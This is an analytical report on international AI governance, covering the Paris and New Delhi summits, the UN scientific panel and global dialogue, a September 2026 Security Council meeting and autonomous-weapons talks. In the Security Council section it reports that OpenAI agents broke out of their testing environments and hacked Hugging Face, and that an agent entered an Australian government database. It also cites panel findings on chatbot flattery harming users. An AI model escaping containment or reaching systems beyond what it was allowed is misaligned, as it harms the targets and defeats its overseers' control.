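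## Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026: the United States refuses one text and signs another

Paris hosted the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, and New Delhi hosted the fourth a year later. The United States sent Vice President JD Vance to Paris, but neither it nor Britain signed the joint statement. It sent a lower-ranking official, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, to New Delhi. He told the other delegations, "We totally reject global governance of AI", but the United States endorsed the summit's declaration.

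Both texts are political declarations, so signing or refusing them changed no state's legal obligations. The two are worth comparing because the same American administration responded to both, at summits in the same series, but with delegations of different rank.

### Who went and who signed

| Government | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | JD Vance, vice president; did not sign | Michael Kratsios, White House science adviser; signed |
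| Britain | Peter Kyle, technology secretary; did not sign | David Lammy, deputy prime minister; signed |
| China | Zhang Guoqing, vice premier; signed | Chen Jiachang, vice-minister of science and technology; signed |
| France | Emmanuel Macron, president and co-chair; signed | Emmanuel Macron, president; signed |
| India | Narendra Modi, prime minister and co-chair; signed | Narendra Modi, prime minister and host; signed |

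Zhang travelled to Paris as President Xi Jinping's special representative, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping's Special Representative and Vice Premier of the State Council* (2025). Lammy led the British team in New Delhi with the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as the UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (2026) announced. Kratsios brought two under secretaries and an ambassador, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

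China may have sent a lower-ranking delegation to New Delhi more because the summit overlapped with Chinese New Year than because of policy. A participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent". But China had already taken part in the drafting. I-AIIG (2026), a Tsinghua University institute, reported that one of its experts joined several rounds of preparatory talks in one of the summit's working groups and made detailed recommendations on the final documents.

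Counts of the Paris signatories vary, probably because some governments joined late. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) gave 58 countries on the day, and ThePrint's *Paris summit calls for human-centric approach* gave 58 plus the European Union and the African Union. The Law Gazette counted 60 national governments plus the two unions. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave the highest figure, 64 signatories including the Vatican.

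The New Delhi total is easier to trace. By 21 February 2026, 86 countries and two organisations had endorsed the declaration, according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). The organisations were the EU and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). New India Samachar, an Indian government magazine, still gave 91 in late March in *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026).

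The endorsers listed by the AI Impact Summit (2026) include both Russia and Ukraine, and both Iran and Israel. A text with such wide agreement usually requires very little of its signatories.

### Two refusals for different reasons

Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, saying that it agreed with much of the text but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The government gave this explanation on the day and repeated it five months later in a letter from a minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), to a member of the House of Lords. Britain did sign other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

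Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found it difficult to pinpoint what the British government disagreed with in the declaration, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The prime minister's office denied that it was following Washington. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it preserved opportunities to work closely with American partners.

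Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, which makes its explanation for refusing to sign in Paris look incomplete. The later text contains nothing on national security and does not include the word "governance". Britain may have expected more from a statement that claimed to deal with governance, or it may have been reluctant to sign without the United States. Its choice matched the American one both times, which is consistent with the second explanation but does not prove it.

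The United States gave no formal reasons for refusing to sign the Paris statement, according to the Law Gazette. It reportedly objected to the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Vance's speech is the best public evidence of his government's thinking. He said he had come to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and argued that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025).

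Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) summarises Vance's four priorities: that American technology be the global standard, that governments avoid excessive regulation, that AI be free of ideological bias, and that its growth benefit workers. Vance also warned against cheap technology from authoritarian states, and he left before Macron's closing address, as DW reported.

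Britain had asked for more substance on governance and security, while the United States wanted less international governance, so a revised Paris statement could hardly have satisfied both.

### What changed in the wording

In the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the Paris signatories called for AI that is "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" and for more "coordination in international governance". They supported the United Nations' planned dialogue on AI governance, praised the safety work at Bletchley Park and Seoul, and said they would keep addressing the risks that AI poses to reliable information. These priorities were imprecise, but safety and international governance remained shared aims.

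The New Delhi text contains neither the word "risk" nor the word "safety". In its closest passage, on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", the endorsers recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policy frameworks that "enable innovation". They also refer to deepening their understanding of "potential security aspects", but name none. The Bletchley declaration, by contrast, included a warning of catastrophic harm.

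The New Delhi text also omits "inclusive" and "sustainable", two words in the title of the Paris statement that Worldcrunch had identified as out of step with the Trump administration's vocabulary. It expresses some of the same ideas in other words. The endorsers write of "welfare for all" and affordable access to AI, and they support energy-efficient systems, where the Paris signatories had called for AI that was sustainable for the planet. They will seek a shared understanding of how AI can serve humanity "while respecting national sovereignty".

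It is not clear which delegation asked for these changes, since the published text does not show who proposed what, and India had its own reasons to favour development over safety. But the United States could endorse the result without retracting anything Vance had argued in Paris.

The drafters also took unusual care to show that the New Delhi declaration was not legally binding. "Voluntary" appears ten times and "non-binding" three times, although nothing in the text resembles a treaty obligation. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026) reproduces the draft that EU governments received on 10 February 2026, which already contained the phrase "voluntary and non-binding". That wording meant no state could later argue, as Greece did over the Aegean communiqué, that the leaders had bound themselves without intending to.

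### Seven subjects and their voluntary outputs

The New Delhi declaration is organised around seven subjects, which the Indian hosts called chakras. Each has at least one named output.

| Subject | Output |
|---|---|
| Access to AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying and expanding successful uses |
| Security and trust | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices, with a guidance note |
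| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge and practices |
| Skills | Guiding principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development |
| Energy and infrastructure | Guiding principles on resilient, innovative and efficient AI, and a playbook on infrastructure |

The endorsing governments "take note of" most of these outputs and "recognize" the rest, which does not commit them to join or use any of the seven. The declaration contains no budget or deadline for the outputs, and it gives no institution the job of checking progress.

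Separately, companies made two promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. One is to work together to produce evidence about AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. That evidence could help governments plan, but producing it is a much lighter commitment than the Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's own threshold.

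Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, criticised the declaration as a set of generic voluntary promises, and its wording supports her criticism. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more hopeful, arguing that any commitment gives governments a base for binding ones.

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights and California's law on safety frameworks give Russell's argument some historical support. But in both cases, the voluntary text contained something legislators could make binding: a list of rights in the first and a described document in the second. The New Delhi declaration contains much less that legislators could use. A parliament could write access to computing power or reporting on energy use into law, but it would have to supply nearly all of the content itself. Russell's point applies better to the habit of meeting, which keeps officials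 from rival states working on shared drafts, than to the text those meetings produced in 2026.

### The American case against global rules

Kratsios explained his government's reasoning at length in New Delhi (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that a policy focused on "safety and speculative risks" makes markets less competitive, protects companies that are already large, and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he described as the basis for a future of abundance that the world abandoned for decades. He also argued that too many international forums keep up "a general atmosphere of fear", and gave the example of the United Nations dialogue on AI governance, which the Paris signatories had supported.

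He also objected that international bodies would centralise control over AI, and that control that officials justify on safety grounds could become tyrannical. He argued that rules should be local because they have to suit "the particular needs and interests of particular people".

Kratsios accepted some regulation and preferred rules for particular uses and sectors. He thought public trust required safeguards and American companies needed legal certainty, and he said the administration was helping legislators draft a national framework covering children, workers and intellectual property, among other things.

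He proposed trade as the alternative to joint rules. He defined sovereignty over AI as owning and using the best available technology for a country's own people, and presented American chips and models as the way to get it. He announced programmes to include partner countries' companies in American export packages, finance purchases, send technical volunteers through the Peace Corps, and develop standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Each programme had a named agency responsible for it, so these national promises were more concrete than anything in the joint declaration.

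Parts of the argument are persuasive. A small country may lose more from lacking access to AI than from a risk its officials cannot assess, and heavy compliance costs can favour big firms. Kratsios spoke for a country that sells the technology, so his case for openness coincides with its commercial interest, although that does not make the case wrong.

The claim that governance must be local is the weakest part of Kratsios's argument. By his own figures, more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American platforms are outside the United States. The Kenyan or Indonesian government can regulate how its citizens use an American model, but it has little control over how the company trains or tests it. For that, it depends on American law or an agreement with the United States. An international agreement also does not need a large bureaucracy. States can agree on one narrow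 duty, such as reporting serious accidents to each other, and leave everything else to national law.

He gave countries a choice between adopting AI for their people and joining international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". The declaration his government endorsed fits "purely symbolic" fairly well. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) interprets the endorsement more generously, as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation even while it opposes binding rules and new international bodies. Chen, the Chinese vice-minister, used his speech at the same summit to promote Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. China and the United States could sign the same text because it did not require them to settle their disagreement over global AI governance.

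### What happened to the outputs, and the plans for Geneva

The Paris summit produced two bodies on AI's energy use: an observatory led by the International Energy Agency and a coalition of companies for sustainable AI. The agency put its observatory online in April 2025. Like the British ministry behind the International AI Safety Report, the agency had the staff and a mandate, and needed no further decision from the signatories.

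France announced more than €109 billion of investment commitments around the summit, according to CSIS. These had even less to do with the joint statement, which required none of them. The timing fits the hypothesis about attention, though some of the investors would presumably have built in France anyway.

A reporting framework for AI developers also launched at the Paris summit. The G7 had designed it, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs it. Companies have since filed reports under it, and the organisers are preparing a second version, according to Brookings.

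Results from New Delhi are harder to find. The documents and platforms for the seven subjects were ready, or nearly ready, when the governments endorsed the declaration, so their publication does not show that a promise was kept. Actual use would be evidence, for instance if laboratories shared computing power through the science network or a ministry adopted a tool from the Trusted AI Commons. Eight months after the summit, there appears to be no public account of either, and the declaration does not require one.

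Brookings puts attendance at the New Delhi summit at 300,000 and describes the event as more of a trade show than a policy conference. According to New India Samachar, 250,946 people took a pledge on responsible AI within 24 hours, setting a Guinness World Record.

Swiss President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host the 2027 summit, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Geneva meeting is scheduled for 21 and 22 June 2027, alongside an annual United Nations conference on useful applications of AI, as reported in NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The hosts' two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity and AI that is trustworthy, responsible and safe, which returns safety to the agenda after the New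 Delhi text left the word out.

Switzerland also wants to establish "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue on AI. That could matter more than another declaration, since each summit so far has had a new host and theme, and no host has had to report on how governments followed up on the previous summit. The published plans do not include a treaty.

The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate for the summit. It expects the event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*. In September 2026 the responsible minister, Albert Rösti, was confident that the summit would succeed despite its rather small budget, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026).

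### Why rank did not predict the signatures

Rank alone did not predict whether a government would sign. The United States refused the Paris text when its vice president led the delegation, then signed a weaker one in New Delhi under a science adviser. Britain also refused in Paris and signed in New Delhi, but its representative rose in rank, from a cabinet minister to the deputy prime minister. China signed both texts, sending a vice premier to Paris and a vice-minister to New Delhi.

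Timing helps to explain this, because most governments know what they will do before their delegations arrive, and whoever speaks at the summit announces that decision. According to Worldcrunch, diplomats negotiate such statements for weeks and leave only a few disputed passages in brackets for the leaders. EU governments finished voting on the Paris statement on the evening of 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025).

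Formal office is also a poor measure of influence over AI policy. Brookings describes Kratsios as an architect of the administration's AI Action Plan, the American strategy published in 2025. In New Delhi he could announce programmes that involved the Commerce Department, the Peace Corps and several public lenders. He ranked below Vance, but he may have known better what the government would carry out. If rank matters because it brings authority over ministries, a presidential adviser with that authority could have more effect on what follows a summit than a minister without it.

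A senior delegation may show that a government takes AI seriously without showing that it supports the summit's text. The United States sent Vice President Vance to Paris and used the occasion to argue against the direction of the earlier summits.

The two summits cannot establish more than this, because too much else changed between them. When the Paris summit met, the administration had been in office for three weeks and had inherited the negotiations. By February 2026 it had a published strategy and an export programme to promote. The host, theme and text also differed. Isolating the effect of rank would require knowing whether Kratsios would have signed in Paris or Vance would have refused in New Delhi, and although both seem unlikely, neither situation occurred.

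Signing is only the beginning of follow-through, and the New Delhi declaration is poor evidence of whether delegation rank affects what comes after. It contains so little to carry out that a government represented by its president and one represented by a vice-minister would be almost equally certain to comply.

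## The United Nations dialogue and scientific panel on AI

The United Nations dialogue on AI that Kratsios criticised in New Delhi held its first session less than five months later, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every UN member has a seat in it, and a panel of forty experts reports to it each year. In 2024, world leaders promised to create both, so they can show what became of a promise made at the highest rank.

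UN bodies differ in their power to bind member states. Each of the 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can set up new bodies, appoint their members and approve budgets, but it can only make recommendations to states about their own conduct. The Security Council, which has fifteen members, can make decisions that bind all UN members. It held a meeting on AI in September 2026.

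### From the Pact for the Future to resolution 79/325

Leaders at the UN General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a long list of political promises, on 22 September 2024. The Global Digital Compact, which covers AI, is an annex to it. Both have the form of a General Assembly resolution, and neither is a treaty. Russia had proposed an amendment to keep the UN out of matters within states' domestic jurisdiction. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Sudan and Syria sided with Russia. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote.

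In the Compact, the leaders decided to establish a scientific panel on AI and start a dialogue on AI governance. Diplomats then negotiated the terms in New York for several months, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted them in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

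The General Assembly adopted the AI text by consensus, which Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, saw as a substantive step at a time when states rarely agree. The United States could have forced a vote on the text but did not. At the same meeting, it demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

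Under the resolution, the panel has forty members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year they write one report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York.

No paragraph of the resolution requires a state or a company to change how it develops, tests or uses AI. The resolution also excludes military AI, which diplomats discuss in separate talks on weapons. It provides no new budget, so the Secretary-General has to find staff "within existing resources". States, companies and foundations may donate if they make their donations public.

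### The American vote against the panel

In February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres nominated forty people from more than 2,600 candidates. This time the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly appointed the forty by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members recorded no vote.

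Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, who Ukraine said managed a leading state-owned bank. China's representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building, which means helping countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI, as a "core issue".

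A counselor, a mid-ranking diplomat, spoke for the United States. She called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the organisation to return to its core missions, including international peace and security. Her rank did not affect the weight of the objection, which matched what Kratsios said in New Delhi the same month.

Under a consensus rule, the United States could have blocked the appointments alone. Because the Assembly can decide by majority, the panel went ahead over the United States' objection. But the majority could not make the United States use the panel's findings or give the panel information about American models.

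The members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which covers overlapping subjects. The UN panel differs in that its members are formally appointed by the General Assembly and come from all five of the UN's regional groups.

About a week before the Geneva meeting, the panel published a preliminary report, which *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises. The panel found that AI agents' capacity to carry out software tasks was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lagged behind. It documented links between severe mental health harms and chatbots' tendency to flatter their users. It also said that governments need evidence to act, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it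 may be too late.

The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent. The other 191 UN members share the remaining tenth, so an agreement among all of them that excluded the United States and China would cover little of the hardware used to build frontier AI.

The co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Their choice probably makes the report easier for governments with opposing policies to accept, but it also means nobody can accuse a government of ignoring the panel's advice.

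### Who came to Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the dialogue, with more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants in all, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). In July the co-chairs had given a lower count of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The meeting was broad on either count, though even the higher one leaves 30 UN members without a delegation.

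Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, who head their countries' missions to the UN in New York, chaired the dialogue. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office that Kratsios directs. She spoke about adoption, economic growth and using AI in ways that preserve liberty. Roberto Viola, the senior official in charge of digital policy at the European Commission, gave the European Union's statement. He argued for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

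Later that month, China hosted its own AI conference in Shanghai, where it promoted a new international organisation for AI. It therefore had another place to pursue its aims, while the United States had said it did not want a global forum of this kind.

Before the meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). (The ITU is the UN agency for digital technologies and helped to run the event.) A government that mainly wants computers, data and training has little reason to push for an agreement that restricts the most advanced models, particularly if it hopes to get access to them.

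At the opening, Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. The states present did not commit to any of these proposals.

### Why the meeting ended with a summary

Resolution 79/325 provides only for the two co-chairs to draft a summary of each year's dialogue, so the delegations would have had to go beyond that plan to adopt a declaration on governing AI. The summary records what the co-chairs heard, and states do not negotiate, sign or vote on it. No government can therefore block it, and none is responsible for its contents. There was no text for the 60 ministers to approve, and there would have been none if countries had sent presidents instead.

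The summary was public by 9 September 2026, about nine weeks after the meeting. López and Tammsaar identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
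- Human rights, and above all the protection of children, need attention at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring them together.

Few governments would disagree with these points, but the points don't require any government to act, since they name no country, sum of money or date. The summary describes investment as "essential", for example, without identifying who should invest. On Abbott and colleagues' scale of obligation, the summary ranks below even the Bletchley declaration, whose wording states had at least agreed on.

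The resolution provides for a firmer outcome from the second dialogue, which meets in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs will hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These would feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The understandings would not be legally binding, but governments would have to negotiate the wording, which would make their disagreements visible.

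### What a universal forum is worth

Supporters' first argument for the dialogue is that it is fairer. Countries with advanced AI industries have written most of the existing rules, while many of the countries most exposed to the consequences had no say. In Geneva every government had equal standing, which no AI summit had offered. Aneja and Gupta (2026), who are otherwise critics of the dialogue, report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa.

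They also point to the combination of a yearly report and a yearly meeting, which lets officials return to a question they left open the year before. The AI summits' changing hosts have not guaranteed this. The UN Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) reports that diplomats and experts at a February 2026 meeting in New York said they did not expect the dialogue to deliver final answers immediately. They wanted it to build trust and a shared understanding, but they also tied its credibility to concrete outcomes, "even if incremental".

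The yearly dialogue has only one more session scheduled, while the panel has a mandate until February 2029. The Assembly will consider during the 2027 review whether both should continue. More than five hundred of the submissions called for the process to continue. Guterres, the main advocate of the process, leaves office at the end of 2026.

Aneja and Gupta object mainly that the UN lacks the authority to turn the discussion into enforceable commitments. They argue that researchers and civil society groups had already documented most of the harms, so another place to describe them would not address the lack of action. They also criticise the panel and the dialogue for discussing harms without identifying the companies and governments responsible. They want the dialogue to set clear expectations on matters that need no further debate, including mandatory disclosures and "enforceable red lines".

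Some of these critics ask for something the dialogue's founders ruled out. Aneja and Gupta, for instance, regret that the use of AI in war was largely missing from Geneva, but resolution 79/325 confines the discussions to civilian uses. The complaint that the dialogue lacks authority is harder to answer. Tammsaar had hoped that Geneva would be AI's "San Francisco moment", but the 1945 conference in San Francisco produced a treaty, the UN Charter, which fifty states signed there and later ratified.

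The United States' distance from the dialogue is a separate weakness. Aneja and Gupta describe the country as absent or peripheral, and "peripheral" is more accurate because Strickland did speak there. A cabinet secretary would have drawn more attention but would presumably have delivered the same message, because the administration had opposed the forum by name since February. Experts convened by Tanner and colleagues on 23 July agreed that any multilateral forum would do better with the United States engaged. They doubted that the Assembly's September meetings would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems.

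The UN nevertheless delivered what leaders had promised in 2024. Within 22 months it had agreed on terms, appointed a panel, published the panel's report and held the first dialogue. The effect of that promise is also unusually clear, because no one else could have created these two UN bodies. As with the International AI Safety Report, the leaders had asked for a defined product that one institution could deliver. It is much less clear whether governments or AI companies have changed their conduct as a result.

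### The Security Council can bind states

Article 25 of the UN Charter requires all members, including those that had no vote, to carry out the Security Council's decisions. No parliament has to ratify them. A substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it by voting against it.

The Council has used this power to make general rules. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, required every state to pass and enforce laws against terrorists and other non-state groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council could in principle do the same for some dangerous uses of AI. Delegates' rank would not be an obstacle, since ambassadors routinely cast the votes that bind all 193 members.

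The Security Council first met to discuss AI in 2023. Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, chaired another meeting in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*. President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea chaired a debate in September 2025, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. None of these meetings appears to have led to a resolution on AI, whether a minister or a head of state chaired it.

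The meeting of 23 September 2026 was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Two months earlier, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government health statistics database.

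France, which held the Council's presidency that month, convened the meeting. It argued that AI belonged on the agenda because the technology makes dangerous expertise in cyber attacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. The table draws on Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) and, for Russia, on *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026) by РАПСИ, a Russian legal news agency.

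| Permanent member | Speaker | Office | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Jean-Noël Barrot | Foreign minister, in the chair | Wanted an international framework to regulate AI |
| Britain | Ed Miliband | Foreign secretary | Said that protecting the public could not be left to companies |
| United States | Michael Kratsios | White House science adviser | Opposed a global regulator and favoured sharing best practices |
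| China | Fu Cong | Ambassador to the UN | Wanted stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation |
| Russia | Alexander Repkin | Deputy ambassador to the UN | Wanted specialised forums that work by consensus |

Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump had taken the same position as his adviser the day before, when he told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. In February an American diplomat had told the UN to leave AI alone and concentrate on peace and security. The United States still objected to joint rules when the Council took up AI as a question of peace and security, which suggests that it objects more to the rules than to the forum.

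Without naming the United States, Fu accused "certain major Powers" of seeking digital hegemony, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He also wanted technology companies to submit to legal regulation and public oversight. China had sent only its ambassador to the Council, but President Xi Jinping was due at the White House the next day for talks that included AI. The ambassador's rank was therefore a poor guide to how much the subject mattered to Beijing.

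Repkin, the lowest-ranking of the five speakers, gave the most developed argument against the Council dealing with AI. He said that Western members dominate it and could use it to impose their interests on everyone else, while Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats to be heard. Russia preferred to discuss AI-enabled cyber attacks and military AI in the UN bodies that already specialise in them, with decisions by consensus. His point about representation is fair, but requiring consensus would make binding rules less likely, because every participant could then block a decision, a power that only the five permanent members have in the Council.

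### What the company heads asked for

The executives made more specific requests than most of the ministers. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks. He also wanted fast systems for reporting and classifying AI incidents, and secure channels for governments and the operators of critical infrastructure to warn each other about threats. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be kept safe.

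Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. States would also need ways to evaluate frontier models and verify that others were keeping their commitments. He wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying other countries of incidents that affect global security.

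Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose company had been the victim in July, suggested requiring developers to share the full records of what their agents do. He warned against letting fear drive policy and argued for open-source tools as a way to spread control beyond a few companies and countries. He told the Council that his company had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools were more restricted, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

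Bengio, who briefed the Council as co-chair of the scientific panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way of reporting one. So all four speakers wanted more disclosure when something goes wrong. Incident reporting is probably the most promising subject for a binding rule, because it is narrow, a failure to report could later come to light, and it requires no agreement on how far AI should be regulated. The companies also have an interest in such rules, because a duty that applies to everyone would remove the disadvantage of disclosing failures that competitors keep quiet.

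The meeting was a briefing, and no resolution or agreed statement appears to have followed within two weeks. A binding text would need the United States and Russia to consent or at least abstain, and neither government gave any sign that it would. Miliband said instead that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, but the G20 cannot make binding decisions.

### The proposed emergency platform for global shocks

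Guterres had also tried to prepare the UN for disasters that spread across borders before diplomats can meet. In a March 2023 policy brief, he asked states to give the Secretary-General standing authority to convene an "emergency platform" automatically after a sufficiently large shock. The proposal covered many kinds of global catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm to people worldwide. His examples included pandemics, the release of a biological agent and large-scale disruption in cyberspace. AI could plausibly cause or worsen the last two.

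The platform would have been a set of agreed procedures rather than a permanent institution. The procedures would have brought governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and others together for a limited time and held them to the contributions they promised. The important part of the request was the automatic trigger, which would have let the Secretary-General act without first asking states to negotiate a mandate during the crisis.

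Leaders did not grant that authority in the Pact for the Future. They recognised the need for a better international response to complex global shocks, upheld the Secretary-General's existing role in convening states, and asked him to consider, in consultation with member states, how to strengthen the UN's response within the powers he already had. Some governments had worried about their sovereignty and about the platform duplicating the Security Council's work. The leaders of nearly every country were represented at the summit, so the rank of delegations does not explain the weaker result. Leaders could have agreed to the trigger but preferred to keep the decision for themselves.

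Nobody appears to have convened such a platform since. The breach at Hugging Face was far too small to count as a global shock, but it gives some idea of how quickly the UN responds without a platform. The attack took place in mid-July 2026. The scientific panel described it in a brief in September, as the General Assembly opened, and the Security Council discussed it on 23 September, about ten weeks after the attack. That month Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality. His successor will inherit the Pact's request to study the UN's response to such threats, but will not have the power Guterres sought to convene a platform.

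## Autonomous weapons and military AI: thirteen years of talks without a treaty

The UN's new panel and dialogue deal only with civilian AI. Governments discuss autonomous weapons separately in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which works by consensus. Russia recommended this kind of forum to the Security Council in September 2026. Two months later, it used the CCW's consensus rule to keep the word "negotiate" out of the plan for the next two years of talks.

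Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. It compares sensor data with a stored description of a target, so the operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as the Turkish outlet Anews explains. A drone whose pilot chooses each target by remote control is not autonomous in this sense.

### The convention and its consensus rule

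States adopted the CCW in 1980 to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. It has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. The convention is a framework, and its five protocols set the rules for particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Campaigners want a sixth protocol on autonomous weapons.

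The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, whether it concerns the agenda or the final text. An unwilling government can instead ask for deletions and softer verbs until the others must choose between a weak text and none. Consensus produced the ban on blinding lasers in 1995, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), but it failed on landmines, and frustrated governments wrote a landmine treaty elsewhere.

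At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, India defended the forum for bringing the major military powers together with a wider membership, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Verity Coyle accused some states of "weaponizing" consensus to prevent progress. Both are probably right. The states with the most to lose from a restriction have a reason to take part because they can veto it.

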